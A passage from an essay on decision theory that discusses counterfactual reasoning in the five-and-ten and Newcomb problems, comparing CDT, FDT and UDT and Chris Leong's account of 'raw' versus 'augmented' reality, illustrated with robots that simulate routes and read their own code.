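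The robot replies that the other route would have taken six hours, and that its duration is a matter of opinion because the robot never used it. The robot also has a better simulator, which includes the whole space station and the robot's own program. No accurate simulation of the station could show the shorter route, because the robot's program did not select it. The judge accepts the customer's simpler simulation, which contains only the pizza and the objects whose gravity bends its path.

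Another delivery robot later explains that all of them try the full simulation at some point. The simulated robot starts a simulation, in which another robot starts a simulation, and so on until the computer runs out of memory. To choose a route, the robots have to use a model that leaves them out and treats the launch velocity as something they can set.

This is a good answer to the five-and-ten problem because the money, like the asteroids, does not depend on the agent's program. The agent can look at a model containing two sums of money and no agent, and see that $10 is more than $5. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has examined the agent's program, so the agent cannot work out what is in the box from a model that leaves the program out. Removing only the robot in the room, while keeping the predictor's guess as it was, gives CDT's answer. To get FDT's answer, one must also remove the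 program from the predictor's calculation, which requires knowing every place it has to be removed from.

### A different choice from a different program

A third possibility is that a robot that did Y would have been running a different program. Source code is one way of carrying out a policy, and the same code cannot produce two policies. If the robot had done Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been B instead of A, and it would have seen B when it read its code.

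On this view, the robot is mistaken to ask what would have happened if it had read A and then done Y, because no robot whose program was A would have done Y. It should instead imagine having read B, which doesn't require imagining an impossible world.

A drawback is that what an agent sees can depend on what it does afterwards. The code that the robot reads in the morning depends on its whole policy, including its choice in the afternoon, whereas we normally assume that a person's observations up to noon depend only on what she did before noon. If the robot's code had been B, the programmers would have written B, and something would have led them to do so. The differences would extend back in time to different starting conditions, chance events or laws, much as Dorr's microscopic differences do.

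The five-and-ten argument also no longer works. The agent can still prove that A takes the $5, but the proof doesn't show what would happen if the agent took the $10, because its program would then not be A.

Critics of the idea worry that the other worlds might be very different from the real one. Suppose a robot has chosen many times between a left path, which has always paid $10, and a right path, which pays $5, so its program has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, the robot has to imagine a program that goes right after the same experience. The most likely world containing such a program might be one in which the right path usually pays $100. The robot would then go right expecting $100 and receive $5.

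This could happen repeatedly. Some programs might have a built-in exception that makes them go right if, after at least ten turns, they have gone right no more than 10% of the time. If some worlds that produce such programs are unusually rich, going right will start to look attractive whenever the robot has gone left more than 90% of the time. The robot would keep returning to the worse path and never learn to avoid it. The critic who proposed this case admits that the outcome is far from certain, because nobody has specified the decision procedure in enough detail.

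A defender can answer that FDT requires the stranger supposition that a program designed to get the most money correctly calculates that $5 is more than $10. It is easier to imagine that the robot wants something besides money, or that its program sometimes fails to get it what it wants. But the robot's choice is then evidence about where it came from, so the robot may be tempted in the same way as the simple follower of EDT who avoids gum in order not to have a dangerous gene.

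The alternative program could instead be A′, which is identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The other world then does not have to be as strange, although someone must still have written the exception. But like Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should imagine being a different kind of agent, this approach gives the robot no reason to cooperate with a matching program that engineers on a distant planet happened to write.

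### One real option and the rest constructed

Chris Leong thinks the search for the right counterfactuals starts from a mistaken idea of them. *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* describes a student with an exam on Friday who can study or go to the beach. The student believes in determinism, concludes that the result has been fixed since the beginning of time, and sees no point in studying.

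Leong distinguishes two ways of looking at the student's situation. "Raw reality" contains only what actually happens. "Augmented reality" also contains counterfactuals that someone has constructed in order to compare options:

Raw reality: either {study and pass} or {beach and fail}, but the student doesn't know which

Augmented reality: {study and pass, beach and fail}

In reality, the student performs only one act and gets only one result, and the result is fixed partly because the act is. The student wrongly infers that the second list also contains only one result. Studying would be pointless only if both entries in that list ended in the same grade.

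One reader asked why anyone needs the second list, since the student could work out what kind of student passes without referring to choices. Leong replied that someone who considers several possible realities, only one of which is real, has already introduced counterfactuals. This reply seems right, and it also applies to the view that an agent needs only its own uncertainty.

Leong develops the idea in *Decisions* (2022), which identifies three beliefs that cannot all be true: that people have libertarian free will, that the present state of the world is fixed independently of what they are about to choose, and that each state of a person's brain leads to only one choice. Leong gives up libertarian free will. The agent then has only one option in raw reality, so a decision problem with two options needs at least one constructed world.

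Since people construct these worlds, they can give them a different past. Leong prefers to change whatever is needed to make the world consistent. If the player takes two boxes in the constructed world, she has a two-boxer's brain there and the predictor left the opaque box empty. The person constructing the world works backwards from the choice, but inside that world causes still come before their effects, so her choice did not cause the past to change.

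Leong accepts that CDT's less consistent worlds are useful in everyday life, where it rarely matters that a different choice would have required a different brain. In Newcomb's problem it does matter, because the predictor examined the brain. Once some changes to the past are necessary, Leong sees no obvious way to allow just a few, and so allows all of them.

A two-boxer will object that the comparison is unfair, since a player with a million in the box and a player without it face different problems. Leong raises the same worry and doesn't claim to answer it conclusively. Calling the worlds constructions makes the objection harder to settle, because a two-boxer can construct her worlds as Lewis does, holding the contents of the box fixed. Neither she nor Leong has misdescribed raw reality, in which the player makes one choice and gets one sum of money.

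### Whether the real robot or a constructed one decides

To explain how an agent uses these worlds, *Decisions* describes an imaginary person who stands outside all of them and picks the one with the most money. Leong argues that this doesn't just move the problem of free will to the outsider, because the predictor predicted the agent inside the world, and the outsider's choice happens neither before nor after the prediction. We can therefore think of the outsider's options as open in the ordinary way without running into Newcomb's problem again.

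But no outsider exists, so the robot itself must make the decision. It goes through the list, ranks the worlds and acts on the result, as Drescher's agent does when it compares the fruit with the cliff. The robot uses descriptions of the robots in the constructed worlds, but those robots don't compare anything because nobody runs them.

One of those descriptions is true of the robot itself, but the robot can't tell which one just by reading its program. The code shows how it will decide, but to find out what A returns, it has to run A, which is the same deliberation it was going to carry out anyway. If it tries to simulate itself first, the simulation starts another simulation, as with the delivery robots.

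A reader of Leong's post on backwards causation concluded, much as Panickssery does, that a player does not really choose, since only a different person could have chosen differently. Leong agreed that this is how things look in raw reality, but also describes the player in a constructed world as "a version of me", which leaves it unclear whether that player and the actual one are the same agent. The actual player can still choose even if they are different agents, just as a chess player can choose her own move by studying how someone else's game went.

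How the robot constructs the other worlds matters more than who is in them, because the method determines whether the robot takes one box or two. The method is part of the robot's program, so a predictor can identify it by reading the program.

Another reader suggested that an agent might hand the decision to someone else, since following UDT amounts to taking the advice of a more forgetful agent. But an adviser that has forgotten too much can't work out a policy, so the robot still has to use everything it knows to choose how forgetful its adviser should be.
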